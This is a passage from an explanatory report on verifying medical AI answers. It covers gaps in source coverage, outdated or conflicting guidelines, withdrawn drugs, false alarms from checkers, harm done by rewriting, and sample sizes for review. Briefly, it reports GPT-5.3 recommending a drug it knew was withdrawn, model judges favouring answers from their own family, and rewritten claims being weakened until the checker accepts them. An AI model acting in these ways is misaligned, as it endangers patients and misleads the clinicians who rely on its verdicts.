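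Sending every unsettled claim to a person is safest in principle, but it takes a lot of time. The researchers in Lisbon needed a median of four minutes to find an answer. At that rate, 700 claims a day would take about 47 hours of work, or about six full-time reviewers. A second detector could help reviewers decide which claims to check first. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4o was right more than 96% of the time on the 30% of questions with the lowest hallucination scores from CHECK, and 70% to 87% of the time on the 40% with the highest. The score measures only how likely a claim is to be wrong, so reviewers should also see early the claims that would do the most harm if wrong.

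A sensible policy would combine the four responses. The system should first search again, since many gaps come from the search. It can then ask the clinician about facts that only she or the patient would know, and label a question as open when experts have found the evidence insufficient. It can release harmless claims with a label. The remaining unsettled claims are fewer and could cause serious harm, so they justify a reviewer's time. If no reviewer is available, the system can withhold them and say which part of the question it has not answered.

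### The cost of withholding whole answers

Some developers may prefer to withhold an entire answer if it contains any uncovered claim, because this avoids the problem of separating a statement from its exceptions. The rule blocks far more than the coverage rate suggests. If the source covers each claim with probability *c* and an answer has *n* claims, then

share of answers blocked = 1 − *c*ⁿ

If each answer makes seven claims and the source covers 90% of claims, a checker that blocks every answer containing an uncovered claim would block 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%, of answers. At 98% coverage, it would block 13%. The source would have to cover 99.3% of claims for the checker to block no more than 5% of answers.

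| Coverage of each claim | 3 claims per answer | 7 claims per answer | 13 claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27% blocked | 52% blocked | 75% blocked |
| 95% | 14% blocked | 30% blocked | 49% blocked |
| 98% | 6% blocked | 13% blocked | 23% blocked |
| 99% | 3% blocked | 7% blocked | 12% blocked |

These lengths are realistic. Answers in the study by Zhang and colleagues had about three sentences with claims. Vladika and colleagues checked answers that had about seven atomic claims on neurology questions and 13 on tumour-board cases. The rule therefore blocks answers most often on complicated cases, where a doctor is most likely to want help.

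The formula assumes that whether the source covers one claim is independent of whether it covers the others in the same answer. In practice, uncovered claims probably cluster. If a guideline does not deal with a rare disease, it will lack most of the claims in an answer about that disease, and those gaps will block one answer instead of several. At 90% coverage and seven claims per answer, the share of answers blocked could range from 10%, if every claim in the blocked answers were uncovered, to 70%, if no answer had more than one uncovered claim. At 98% coverage, the range is 2% to 14%.

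Factual errors seem to cluster in this way. Kim, Sohn and colleagues examined answers that averaged about 20 statements. When GPT-4o cited a relevant passage, 97.1% of its statements were factual. If all its statements were that accurate and errors were independent, about 56% of 20-statement answers would contain no error. The observed share was 62% with retrieved passages and 68% without. The comparison is rough because answers varied in length, and it concerns factual errors rather than claims the source does not cover. A hospital can avoid assuming independence by counting how many of its own answers contain at least one uncovered claim.

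### How to measure coverage

A developer can measure coverage on real questions before the system goes into use. The procedure below adapts methods from the studies above.

1. Collect every question that clinicians ask over a set period in the place where they will use the system. Viegas Dias and colleagues excluded 16 questions as incomplete or badly written, but a test of coverage should keep such questions because the system will receive them too.
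2. Run the complete system on the questions and split its answers into claims, keeping each inference as a separate claim. Ask clinicians who have not seen the answers to list the facts that a good answer would need, so that omissions also count.
3. Have two people search the source by hand for every claim and every necessary fact that the checker left unsettled. If either of them finds it, record a failure of the search or of the judge. Otherwise, record whether the fact is absent, medicine has not settled it, or it concerns the patient.
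4. Have at least three clinicians grade each claim by the harm that could follow if it were false and someone acted on it, and by the harm that could follow if the system withheld it. The scale that Wu and colleagues used, which draws on World Health Organization definitions of mild, moderate and severe harm, covers both wrong actions and missing ones.
5. Report coverage separately for each grade, along with the share of answers that the source covers completely.
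6. Repeat the measurement whenever the source, the search program or the answering model changes.

The number of severe claims determines how many questions the developer needs. If the source covers all 150 severe claims in a sample, each from a different answer, the developer can be 95% confident that it covers at least 98% of severe claims. If the 150 claims come from only 30 answers, the evidence is weaker because the claims that the source does not cover may cluster in the same answers.

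An overall average can hide the gaps that matter most. Suppose that 200 questions produce 1,400 claims with these results:

| Possible harm if the claim is false | Claims | Uncovered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild or none | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |
| Moderate | 300 | 30 | 90% |
| Severe | 100 | 20 | 80% |
| All claims | 1,400 | 100 | 93% |

The developer could truthfully advertise 93% coverage, although the source would not settle one in five of the claims that could do severe harm.

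## Sources that are out of date, in conflict or altered

A check can also fail even when the source has an entry on the claim. The entry may be out of date, another trusted source may contradict it, or someone may have altered it. These failures are harder to notice than a missing entry because the checker returns a firm verdict with a real reference.

### Superseded advice

In 2007 NICE, which writes guidelines for the health service in England, recommended graded exercise therapy for ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome). The therapy increases a patient's activity in fixed steps. NICE reversed this advice in 2021. *ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) uses the change to show how guidelines can mislead a system that answers medical questions. A checker that still used the 2007 text would pass the claim that doctors should offer the therapy and reject the claim that they should not. The audit of answers about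 European heart guidelines also found version mismatches.

Medical advice changes often enough that a trusted source may be out of date. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) identified 1,535 questions that Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, had reviewed more than once. Cochrane's conclusion had changed on 512 of them, or one in three. In *Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations*, a search of newer research found that 25 of 113 Spanish recommendations potentially needed an update after four to five years. Advice on COVID-19 changed much faster, with recommendations about treatments and other interventions lasting a median of 354 days, according to *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*.

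The Spanish figure concerns guidelines that their publishers had not yet revised. Even a hospital that loads each new version on the day it appears can therefore still check answers against old evidence. Since the hospital can't remove the publishers' delay, it can show clinicians the guideline's date beside the verdict.

If the checker is a language model, its memory may also be out of date. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about differences between older and newer versions of the same guidelines. GPT-5 chose the outdated answer 15% of the time. One set of search tools raised its accuracy on current advice by 5.6 percentage points, and another lowered it by 3.2. In one failure, the model retrieved the right guideline along with other web pages, and Guan and colleagues attribute the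 error mainly to conflicts among these sources. GPT-5 is no longer among the best models, and newer ones may do better, but keeping superseded versions out of the search is still safer.

Deleting old versions would remove the source needed to check claims about past care, such as a claim that a patient's treatment in 2019 followed the guideline in force that year. Models are poor at recalling old advice: when questions asked what the earlier guideline had recommended, their accuracy was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current advice. It is better to keep every version with its start and end dates, and to search only the current one unless the claim is about the past.

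### Withdrawn drugs

Drug withdrawals offer a simple test of whether a check can correct outdated knowledge. For *Trust but Verify*, Osama, Amjad and colleagues (2026) wrote 103 multiple-choice questions. The most plausible answer to each was a drug that regulators or manufacturers had since withdrawn or banned, or that carried a boxed warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. One such drug is rofecoxib, a painkiller its maker withdrew in 2004 because of heart risks.

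In their system, a single language model plays five roles, or agents, each with its own instructions. A router decides whether a question is medical, and a general chat agent answers those that are not. For medical questions, a clinical agent chooses a treatment, and an extractor picks out the drug and the condition from the answer. A safety auditor then searches the web for official notices about the drug and returns "safe" or "unsafe". If the drug is "unsafe", the clinical agent tries again without it, up to three times. If it finds no safe option, the system makes no recommendation.

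The researchers compared this system with the same models answering alone.

| Model | Chose the withdrawn, banned or warned-about drug: alone → with audit | Error rate in the paper: alone → with audit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 97% → 34% | 99% → 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92% → 31% | 98% → 39% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 77% → 31% | 94% → 41% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 80% → 28% | 90% → 36% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84% → 26% | 99% → 36% |

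The error rate fell by 57% to 64% in relative terms across the five models. Osama and colleagues report a reduction of about 53%, but that figure is the smallest fall in percentage points among the models. The audit therefore worked somewhat better than the paper's summary suggests, though the models still chose the problem drug in more than a quarter of cases.

The two columns differ because the error rate seems to count every definite answer as an error, even when the model chose another option. The paper does not show that those other options were unsafe, so the middle column is the better measure of danger.

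Some of the remaining errors may occur because the auditor returns "safe" whenever it finds no record of a withdrawal, even if the search failed. The graph checker that Alber and colleagues built instead treated missing entries as false. In addition, only 74% to 86% of calls to the agents succeeded, depending on the model.

The study cannot show how often the audit would block a suitable drug, because none of the questions had a safe drug as its intended answer. A system that refused every question would have had an error rate of zero. This matters in practice because drugs with boxed warnings were included, and doctors prescribe many of them every day. Metformin is one of them, so an audit that blocked every drug with a boxed warning would rule it out for all patients.

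Osama and colleagues also tried a few questions on commercial models with web search. GPT-5.3 found that rofecoxib had left the market and recommended it anyway. These trials are too few to give an error rate, but they suggest a simpler design: a hospital keeps a table of withdrawn drugs, and an ordinary program blocks any drug listed there. The table would need to record each withdrawal's country and the form of the drug. Bromfenac, another painkiller in the study, is no longer available as a capsule in the United States, but doctors still prescribe it as eye drops.

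### When trusted sources disagree

Hospitals commonly use commercial databases to check whether two drugs are safe together. In *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) ran 130 prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates through three of these databases, Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com. Together, the databases reported interactions in 1,143 pairs of drugs. Only 107 of these pairs (9.4%) were reported by all three, and 799 were reported by just one.

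Even among the 107 shared pairs, the databases agreed on severity for only 39 and on management (what to do) for only 35. Their agreement scores were 0.16 for severity and 0.06 for management, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had to fit each database's wording into common categories, so some of the disagreement may be about words such as "caution" and "monitor".

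Other comparisons also found that sources disagree about drug interactions. *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* found that only 318 of 1,684 interactions appeared in all three databases, and that 110 interactions were rated mild in one database and severe in another. Carollo and Trifirò (2026), in *Standardizing and Comparing Management Recommendations for Potential Drug-Drug Interactions*, found generally limited agreement on how to manage interactions.

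Suppose a patient takes amiodarone for an irregular heartbeat, and her doctor asks whether she can also take clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots. The table shows the advice Shareef and colleagues found and the verdict each of two possible answers would get when checked against it.

| Database | Severity and advice | "She can take both without extra precautions" | "She should avoid taking both" |
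|---|---|---|---|
| Micromedex | Major, avoid | Refuted | Supported |
| Lexicomp | Minor, no action | Supported | Refuted |
| Drugs.com | Moderate, monitor | Refuted | Refuted |

Even a perfect checker would give opposite verdicts depending on which database the hospital had bought. The study does not show which database is right, because it did not compare the databases with patient outcomes.

Guidelines also conflict with each other. *Concordance of recommendations across clinical practice guidelines for the management of hypertension* compared six Southeast Asian guidelines with two international ones. Among the recommendations that at least one of the six addressed adequately, it found agreement on 33 of 55 American recommendations and 32 of 49 European ones.

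Choosing the newer document does not always resolve a conflict. NICE no longer recommends cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment, as a primary treatment for ME/CFS, but IQWiG, a German institute that assesses medical evidence, reported that it has a short-term benefit. Chen traces the disagreement to different readings of the same trial.

Chen's system handles this with a list of known conflicts. When a question concerns one of them and the retrieved passages disagree, the system prompts the model to present both positions and name their sources. The system scored 92.5% on questions about conflicts between guidelines. The same model scored 87.6% without sources and 86.2% with ordinary retrieval, so supplying the conflicting guidelines without the list did not help. Another language model did the scoring, so small differences between these figures mean little. The list covers only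 four areas of conflict in one disease, and someone has to identify each conflict before the system can report it.

Guidelines for two diseases can also conflict when a patient has both. A guideline on joint pain might recommend ibuprofen to someone whose kidney disease makes it dangerous. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) proposes rewriting each recommendation as a condition and an action. A program can then look for recommendations that apply to the same patient but call for incompatible actions.

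Sometimes the right source depends on where the patient lives. In 2026, the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) began maintaining its own childhood vaccine schedule, which differs from the one issued by the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). By late January, at least 28 state health departments had said they would follow the AAP's schedule instead of the CDC's, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Pediatric group breaks with CDC's revised vaccine schedule*. The AAP recommends a first dose of hepatitis B vaccine within 24 hours of birth. For babies who do not receive that dose and whose mothers tested negative, the CDC's changed advice was to wait until at least two months of age, according to KHA's *Current Report Articles*.

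The legal status of the federal vaccine schedule also changed during the year. In March, a court issued a preliminary injunction against changes to the schedule (Techdirt, *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS*, 2026). In August, an executive order called for fewer routine vaccines, according to Parker (2026) in *WashU Expert*. A hospital therefore has to keep track of court rulings and government orders as well as new research.

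### Protecting a source from alteration

Research has shown that false papers can corrupt knowledge graphs built automatically from the medical literature. A mistaken edit or a faulty update can do similar damage. Four defences reduce the risk, though each misses some errors that the others can catch.

Provenance means recording where each entry came from, when it entered the source and who approved it. With this record, the hospital can find and remove every entry that depends on a paper if a journal retracts it. A reference alone does not make an entry reliable, because the paper it cites may be false.

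In human curation, an expert reads the evidence before an entry goes into use. This is too slow for any hospital to review hundreds of thousands of triplets. A hospital could still review the entries that might cause severe harm if wrong, such as doses, contraindications and interactions, and require that no verdict rest on unreviewed entries alone.

A digital signature lets a hospital detect changes made to a source after its publisher approved it. The publisher computes the signature from the file with a secret key, and the hospital checks it with the matching public key. If anyone has changed even one character, the check fails. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) describes software that verifies a signed part of a knowledge graph before using it, and records its own actions in signed logs that reveal tampering. A valid signature shows who issued the file and that nobody has changed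 it since, but a file that was already wrong when it was signed will also pass the check.

A second source can expose such errors if it is independent of the first, since two databases that copy the same paper will repeat its mistakes. But a warning should not be dismissed just because the second source lacks it. In the study by Shareef and colleagues, Micromedex and Lexicomp together reported 761 interacting drug pairs, but only 235 appeared in both. A hospital that acted only on interactions found in both would ignore 69% of them. It would do better to have a pharmacist review the disagreements, starting with the interactions that could do the most harm.

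### Upkeep

Whoever deploys the checker should name an owner for each source who has the authority to suspend it. In a hospital, the chief pharmacist might own the drug interaction database and a senior cardiologist the heart guidelines. Without a named owner, the hospital and the supplier may each assume that the other is following changes in medical advice.

The system should store the source, its version and its jurisdiction with every verdict. For the claim that doctors should offer graded exercise for ME/CFS, the record might read "refuted, NICE guideline NG206, England", followed by the date of the check. If the guideline changes, the hospital can then find the answers that were checked against the old version and warn the clinicians who received them.

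Each source also needs a deadline for loading updates. A hospital that loads new versions once a year will be about six months late on average, so it will check answers against the previous advice for roughly half the life of a recommendation that lasts 354 days. A deadline of a few weeks may be enough for most guidelines, but the hospital should load drug withdrawals and urgent safety notices within a day. If the source's owner misses a deadline, the checker should stop issuing verdicts from that source and mark the claims as unsettled.

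After every change, the developer should rerun a fixed set of claims with known verdicts. Some should be claims whose verdict the update ought to reverse, to confirm that the old text no longer appears in the search or the file. Others should be true claims that the update does not affect, including recommendations of safe drugs, because an update can also create false alarms. The developer should keep the previous version in case the new one fails, but block any entries in it that the publisher has withdrawn.

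The hospital should also decide how to handle conflicts before they arise. The system can first discard superseded versions and sources that do not apply where the patient is treated. If the remaining sources disagree, it should show each position with its source, and send the claim to a specialist if a mistake could cause severe harm. For the patient on amiodarone, the doctor would see all three pieces of advice about clopidogrel, and a pharmacist would decide which to follow.

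## Measuring how often the checker is wrong

To measure how often a checker is wrong, someone has to judge the claims without relying on its verdicts. Counting flags treats every flagged claim as an error and every accepted claim as correct. If the checker flags 5% of claims before rewriting and 1% afterwards, the system would therefore appear to have removed four-fifths of the errors, even if some of the checker's verdicts were wrong. Suppose a model puts the eGFR cut-off for metformin at 20, and the checker misreads the label and accepts the claim. The count would miss this error. If the checker instead rejected the correct cut-off of 30, the count would treat the correct claim as an error, and then treat its replacement as a correction once the model gave a number that the checker accepted.

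In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid measured how often a cardiology system's checker was wrong. They reviewed every flag by hand, and a doctor reviewed a sample of the claims the checker accepted.

### What the flags contained

Masimov and colleagues prepared 160 questions about four European guidelines, which cover valve disease, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), heart muscle disease and prevention. 100 of the questions each describe a patient from a published case report, and the other 60 are about facts such as thresholds. The researchers turned the guidelines into 627 structured records and compared every table and figure with the original, so that copying errors would not distort the results.

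OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory in six or seven sentences. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and much cheaper model, then split the answer into claims. It compared each general medical claim with five guideline passages and marked the claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable. Supported and unverifiable claims passed, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the refuted ones, for up to three rounds.

The researchers tried four ways of searching the guidelines and ran each three times, which gave 1,920 checked answers. In each run, they checked the same first answers with all four search methods.

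| Search set-up | Flags | True hallucinations among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 525 large passages | 141 | 63 | 44.7% |
| 1,035 small passages | 154 | 72 | 46.8% |
| Small passages from the relevant guideline | 157 | 71 | 45.2% |
| Small passages from the relevant section | 154 | 78 | 50.6% |

The last set-up did best, but the researchers had supplied the section each question came from, which a hospital's system would often have to guess.

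Fewer than half of the 606 flags were hallucinations.

| What the reviewers found | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination: the claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| Checker error: the claim agrees with the guideline | 235 | 39% |
| Difference between sources: another source supports the claim, and the guideline does not directly contradict it | 50 | 8% |
| Version mismatch: the claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

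A developer who counted every flag as a hallucination would therefore report about twice as many as the system had caught.

The true precision may be a little higher. A hospital would want to know about a claim that follows an outdated guideline, and counting these version mismatches as real errors raises precision to 53%. The doctor also confirmed only the hallucination labels, so some of the 235 "checker errors" could be real errors that the other reviewers did not recognise. The 606 flags concern only 160 different claims, 59 of them hallucinations, because many flags repeat the same claim in another run or set-up.

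Other checkers also raise many false alarms. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that human reviewers confirmed 97% of the "supported" verdicts from VeriScore, a checker for general text, but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a system that answers medical questions for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. The system's purpose-built hallucination detector had a precision of 36% to 57%, because it also flagged refusals and incomplete answers.

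### Verdicts that change between runs

A single run of the cardiology system caught 36% to 41% of the 59 hallucinations, depending on the search set-up. Three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Of the hallucinations that a set-up caught in at least one run, only about 12% were caught in all three. Masimov and colleagues attribute this inconsistency to randomness in the models. They recommend running the system three times where catching errors matters most, since each checked answer cost less than two cents.

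Repeating only the check could help much less. Each run began with a new answer, so if GPT-5.4 made an error in only one run, the checker had only one chance to catch it. The figures therefore reflect inconsistency in both the checker and the answering model. A developer can measure the checker's inconsistency separately by checking one saved answer several times.

The recall figures are also too high, because the 59 hallucinations are only those that at least one run flagged. The total leaves out any that every run missed.

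Two studies outside medicine tested how consistently a model judges the same text. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two answers to each of 50 prompts, repeating each comparison ten times at its least random setting. It changed its verdict at least once on 20% of the prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 was more consistent in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), where all eight of its verdicts agreed in 91% of 774 cases. A consistent checker can still be wrong every time, so consistency needs to be measured separately from accuracy.

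Repeated checks can also help reviewers decide where to look first. In the cardiology audit, 56% of the claims flagged under all four search set-ups were hallucinations, compared with 26% of those flagged under only one. Requiring flags from at least three set-ups would have raised precision per distinct claim from 37% to 51%, but would have missed 21 of the 59 hallucinations.

### Errors introduced by rewriting

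After rewriting, 96% to 99% of the final answers contained no flagged claims. The rest contained 76 flagged claims, and 27 of these were false alarms and 49 were real errors. Rewriting had introduced 17 of the 49 errors, or 35%.

Masimov and colleagues explain that when the checker rejects a correct claim, the model is told to fix something that is not wrong. It may replace the claim with a false one, weaken it until the checker accepts it, or leave it unchanged. The table compares what happened to the 59 hallucinations and to the 75 different claims that the checker wrongly flagged.

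| Result after rewriting | Hallucinations | Correct claims, wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Wrong because of the rewrite | 4 | 15 |
| Unchanged despite the flag | 1 | 12 |
| Still flagged after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Different results in different runs or set-ups | 2 | 5 |

Rewriting fully repaired 64% of the hallucinations and made 20% of the wrongly flagged claims false. At these rates, rewriting adds more errors than it repairs when fewer than about 24% of flags are correct. With 24 correct flags out of 100, it would repair about 15 claims and make about 15 of the other 76 false. The share of correct flags falls as the answering model improves, so a rewriting step that helps with one model could do harm with a better one.

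A single figure for improvement would hide how many correct answers revision makes wrong. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) separates the recovery rate, the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, from the harm rate, the share of correct answers that it makes wrong. For example, if 950 of 1,000 claims are correct, a revision step with a 60% recovery rate and a 4% harm rate fixes 30 of the 50 errors but introduces 38 new ones. The survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) also recommends measuring corrections and new errors separately.

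More rounds of checking do not necessarily help. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had models answer questions about medical images, then check and revise their own answers over five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had the checker's approval, while only 1.5% to 5.9% were correct. The models were fairly small and had only the image to consult. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models became worse at recognising correct answers over successive rounds, though correction still fixed more answers than it made wrong.

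### Agreement between checkers

Two checkers can agree and both be wrong. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge all 606 flagged claims again, along with 300 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had marked as supported, using the same passages. The two models agreed on 74.2% of the 906 claims, counting "unverifiable" as acceptance.

Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

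*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each checker flagged claims at random at its usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this test *p*ₑ was about 48% and kappa was 0.505.

The raw percentage of agreement depends heavily on the mix of claims. Two-thirds of the claims in this test had flags, compared with about 4% in the full experiment. If the two checkers disagreed about flagged and unflagged claims at the same rates there, they would agree on about 95% of all claims, but kappa would be only about 0.48. A figure of 95% agreement may therefore mainly reflect the fact that both checkers accept most claims.

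GPT-5.4 confirmed 82% of the true hallucinations, but it also rejected 113 of the 235 claims the human reviewers judged correct. Keeping only the flags both models agreed on would raise precision from 47% to 61% but lose 18% of the hallucinations GPT-4.1-mini caught.

Two checkers can also share a mistake. *JuryProbe* (2026) tested panels of three language models on 190 false scientific claims. Without a source to consult, one panel unanimously accepted 5% of the claims and another unanimously accepted 11%. When the panels checked every accepted claim against evidence, they wrongly accepted fewer than 2%.

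Shared mistakes are more likely when the models are similar. All six models that Jin and colleagues tested were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after allowing for how lenient each one was in general. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on logic, mathematics and general knowledge. Checking improved results most when the answering model and the checker came from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, and least when a model checked itself. In the cardiology audit, the second checker was the model that had written the answers, and OpenAI made both checkers. A model from another company might have found errors that both missed.

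A judge from a different model family still can't replace clinicians. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested eight models as judges of clinical answers, and none matched the level of agreement among physicians on all five tasks. A judge can also perform well on correct material but poorly on errors. According to the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), the kappa between Claude Opus 4.6 and human experts was 0.78 on unaltered medical concepts and 0.24 on altered ones.

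Clinicians also disagree about whether an answer is acceptable. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, asked whether models' answers allowed for details the researcher had removed from the conversation. Of 50 answers, one clinician approved 52% and another 70%, so a test's error rate could vary greatly depending on which clinician's judgement it relies on. Four model judges approved 66% to 84% of the answers and tended to favour those from their own company's model.

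### Errors among accepted claims

Reviewing only the claims the checker flagged cannot reveal the errors it missed. In the cardiology audit, the doctor therefore reviewed 100 of the 300 claims that the checker had marked as supported and GPT-5.4 had rechecked. The doctor did not see either model's verdicts. The sample consisted of all 11 claims on which GPT-5.4's verdict differed from the checker's and 89 of the other 289.

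Three of the 11 disputed claims were wrong, as were two of the 89 undisputed claims. The raw rate of five in 100 overstates the error rate because disputed claims are overrepresented in the sample. After weighting each group by its true size, Masimov and colleagues estimate a miss rate among accepted claims of 3.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. The upper limit is probably slightly low, because undisputed claims make up 96% of the total and the interval for that group alone extends to 7.8%.

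All five errors were small departures from the guideline. Two gave a threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170, and one presented a weaker recommendation as a strong one. Such errors are hard to notice, though not all of them would harm a patient.

The main result is that 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained a genuine error. This counts only errors in claims that the checker was still flagging at the end, so it omits errors in claims that the checker had accepted. It may also omit some harm from rewriting, since the paper mentions 44 instances of such harm but only 17 appear among the flagged errors in the final answers.

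The study's published figures suggest that roughly 21% of answers contained at least one wrong claim that the checker accepted, more than ten times the headline figure. The checker accepted 14,274 claims, or about 7.4 per answer. If 3.2% of accepted claims are wrong and errors are independent, the formula for uncovered claims gives 1 − 0.968⁷·⁴, or about 21%. Across the confidence interval, the estimate ranges from 5% to 40%. The researchers did not measure this share directly.

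The result depends on which claims the 14,274 include. Adding the 606 flags gives 14,880, exactly four times 3,720. This suggests that the 14,274 are all the first-round claims that the checker did not refute, including the unverifiable ones, counted once for each search set-up. The doctor reviewed only supported claims, so nobody measured the error rate among the unverifiable ones. If five of the 7.4 claims in a typical answer were supported, about 15% of answers would contain an error from those claims alone.

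Errors may also cluster in the same answers. If every accepted claim in the affected answers were wrong, 3.2% of answers would be affected, which is still nearly twice the headline figure. If no answer contained more than one wrongly accepted claim, the share would be about 24%.

Masimov and colleagues describe a reduction of roughly an order of magnitude, from 284 hallucinations to 32 answers with errors, but the first figure counts claims and the second counts answers. Counted as claims, errors fell from 284 to 49, slightly less than sixfold. The estimated miss rate of 3.2% implies about 452 more errors among the accepted claims. If rewriting left those unchanged, the total fell from 736 to 501, or by about a third. Across the confidence interval for the miss rate, the reduction ranges from 19% to 62%.

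On these figures, the checker caught 284 of 736 errors, a sensitivity of about 39%. The checker for cancer guidelines missed about half of the false claims outside its tuning set. The estimate for cardiology is much less certain because it depends on five errors found by one doctor, who also approved the questions and co-wrote the paper.

### Hallucinations that rubric scores miss

Reviewing individual claims takes time, so a developer might prefer to use a medical benchmark. Many benchmarks now score answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these scores fall when an answer contains a dangerous error.

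The researchers took answers written by OpenAI's o3 and had another model add one error to each, such as a wrong dose, a missed contraindication or an invented study. For example, it replaced the recommended painkillers with aspirin in an answer about a child's ear infection. The researchers then scored the original and altered answers against the same rubric.

| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Same score | Altered answer scored higher |
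|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31% | 58% | 11% |
| LiveMedBench | 16% | 77% | 7% |
| HealthBench Professional | 7% | 89% | 4% |

Twelve clinical reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, looked at 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each. In 80% of the reviews, they judged that the added error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They said so in every review of a wrong dose or threshold, yet HealthBench scores fell for only 20% of answers with a wrong dose and 16% of those with a wrong threshold.

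Rubrics miss these errors because the people who write them set the criteria in advance and cannot list every number a model might get wrong. An answer can meet a criterion such as "recommends a suitable painkiller" even if it gives a dose ten times too high. A high rubric score therefore cannot show that a checker has removed the dangerous errors, or that there were few to begin with.

Farrow and colleagues then used web searches to check the claims in 380 HealthBench pairs whose scores had tied. The search-based checker caught about 78% of the planted errors. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, but nobody had verified those answers, so it is unclear how many flags were false alarms.

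### A test protocol

Together, these studies suggest the following procedure for testing a checker before clinical use.

1. Use the real questions collected to measure coverage, and save the model's first answer to each. Every later step should use the same saved answers.
2. Run the checker at least three times on each answer, and report how often its verdicts change.
3. Run a second checker from a different model family, and record where the two disagree.
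4. Have clinicians judge all the flagged claims, or a random sample if there are too many. Record separately the hallucinations, the checker errors, the differences between sources and the version mismatches.
5. Draw a random sample of accepted claims, with supported and unverifiable claims in separate groups. Mix them with the flagged claims and hide the verdicts, so that the reviewers cannot tell which is which. Include extra claims on which the checkers disagreed, and weight the results accordingly.
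6. Have two clinicians judge each claim independently and a third settle disagreements. For every error, ask whether it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and how much harm could follow.
7. If the system rewrites claims, compare the answers before and after. Report the errors repaired and the errors introduced, and count the final answers that contain at least one error of each severity.

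The developer can then use the measured sensitivity and specificity to estimate error rates from later flag counts, without a full review each time. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the correction, which for a checker becomes

true error rate = (share of claims flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

where the false-alarm rate is 1 − specificity. If a checker with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% flags 17% of claims, the estimate is (0.17 − 0.10) ÷ 0.70, or 10%. But if specificity has slipped to 86% on new questions, the same flags imply an error rate of only 4.5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that such mismatches matter most when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. The developer should therefore repeat the human review whenever the model, the source or the type of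 question changes.

### How many claims to review

A high score on a small test is weak evidence that a checker is accurate. *DIASENTINEL* (2026) describes a diabetes screening system whose guideline checker wrongly flagged none of 20 supported claims, a specificity of 100%. A checker that wrongly flags 13% of supported claims would still pass all 20 about 6% of the time.

For a test that finds no errors, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) sets out the exact calculation. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent claims contain no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below a limit *L*, that chance must be at most 5% when *p* equals *L*, so

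*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *L*)

For a limit of 0.1%, this gives 2,995 claims. The requirement rises quickly if the reviewers find an error.

| Miss rate to rule out | Claims needed if reviewers find no error | Claims needed if they find one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

The doctor in the cardiology audit reviewed 100 claims. Even if these had been a simple random sample and all had been correct, the true miss rate could still have been as high as about 3%.

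At an average of 7.4 accepted claims per answer, a miss rate of 0.1% per claim would still leave an error in about 0.7% of answers, assuming errors are independent.

The formula assumes that the claims are independent, so the safest design is to take one claim from each of about 3,000 different answers. It also assumes that the reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 80% of errors, the sample needs about 3,740 claims.

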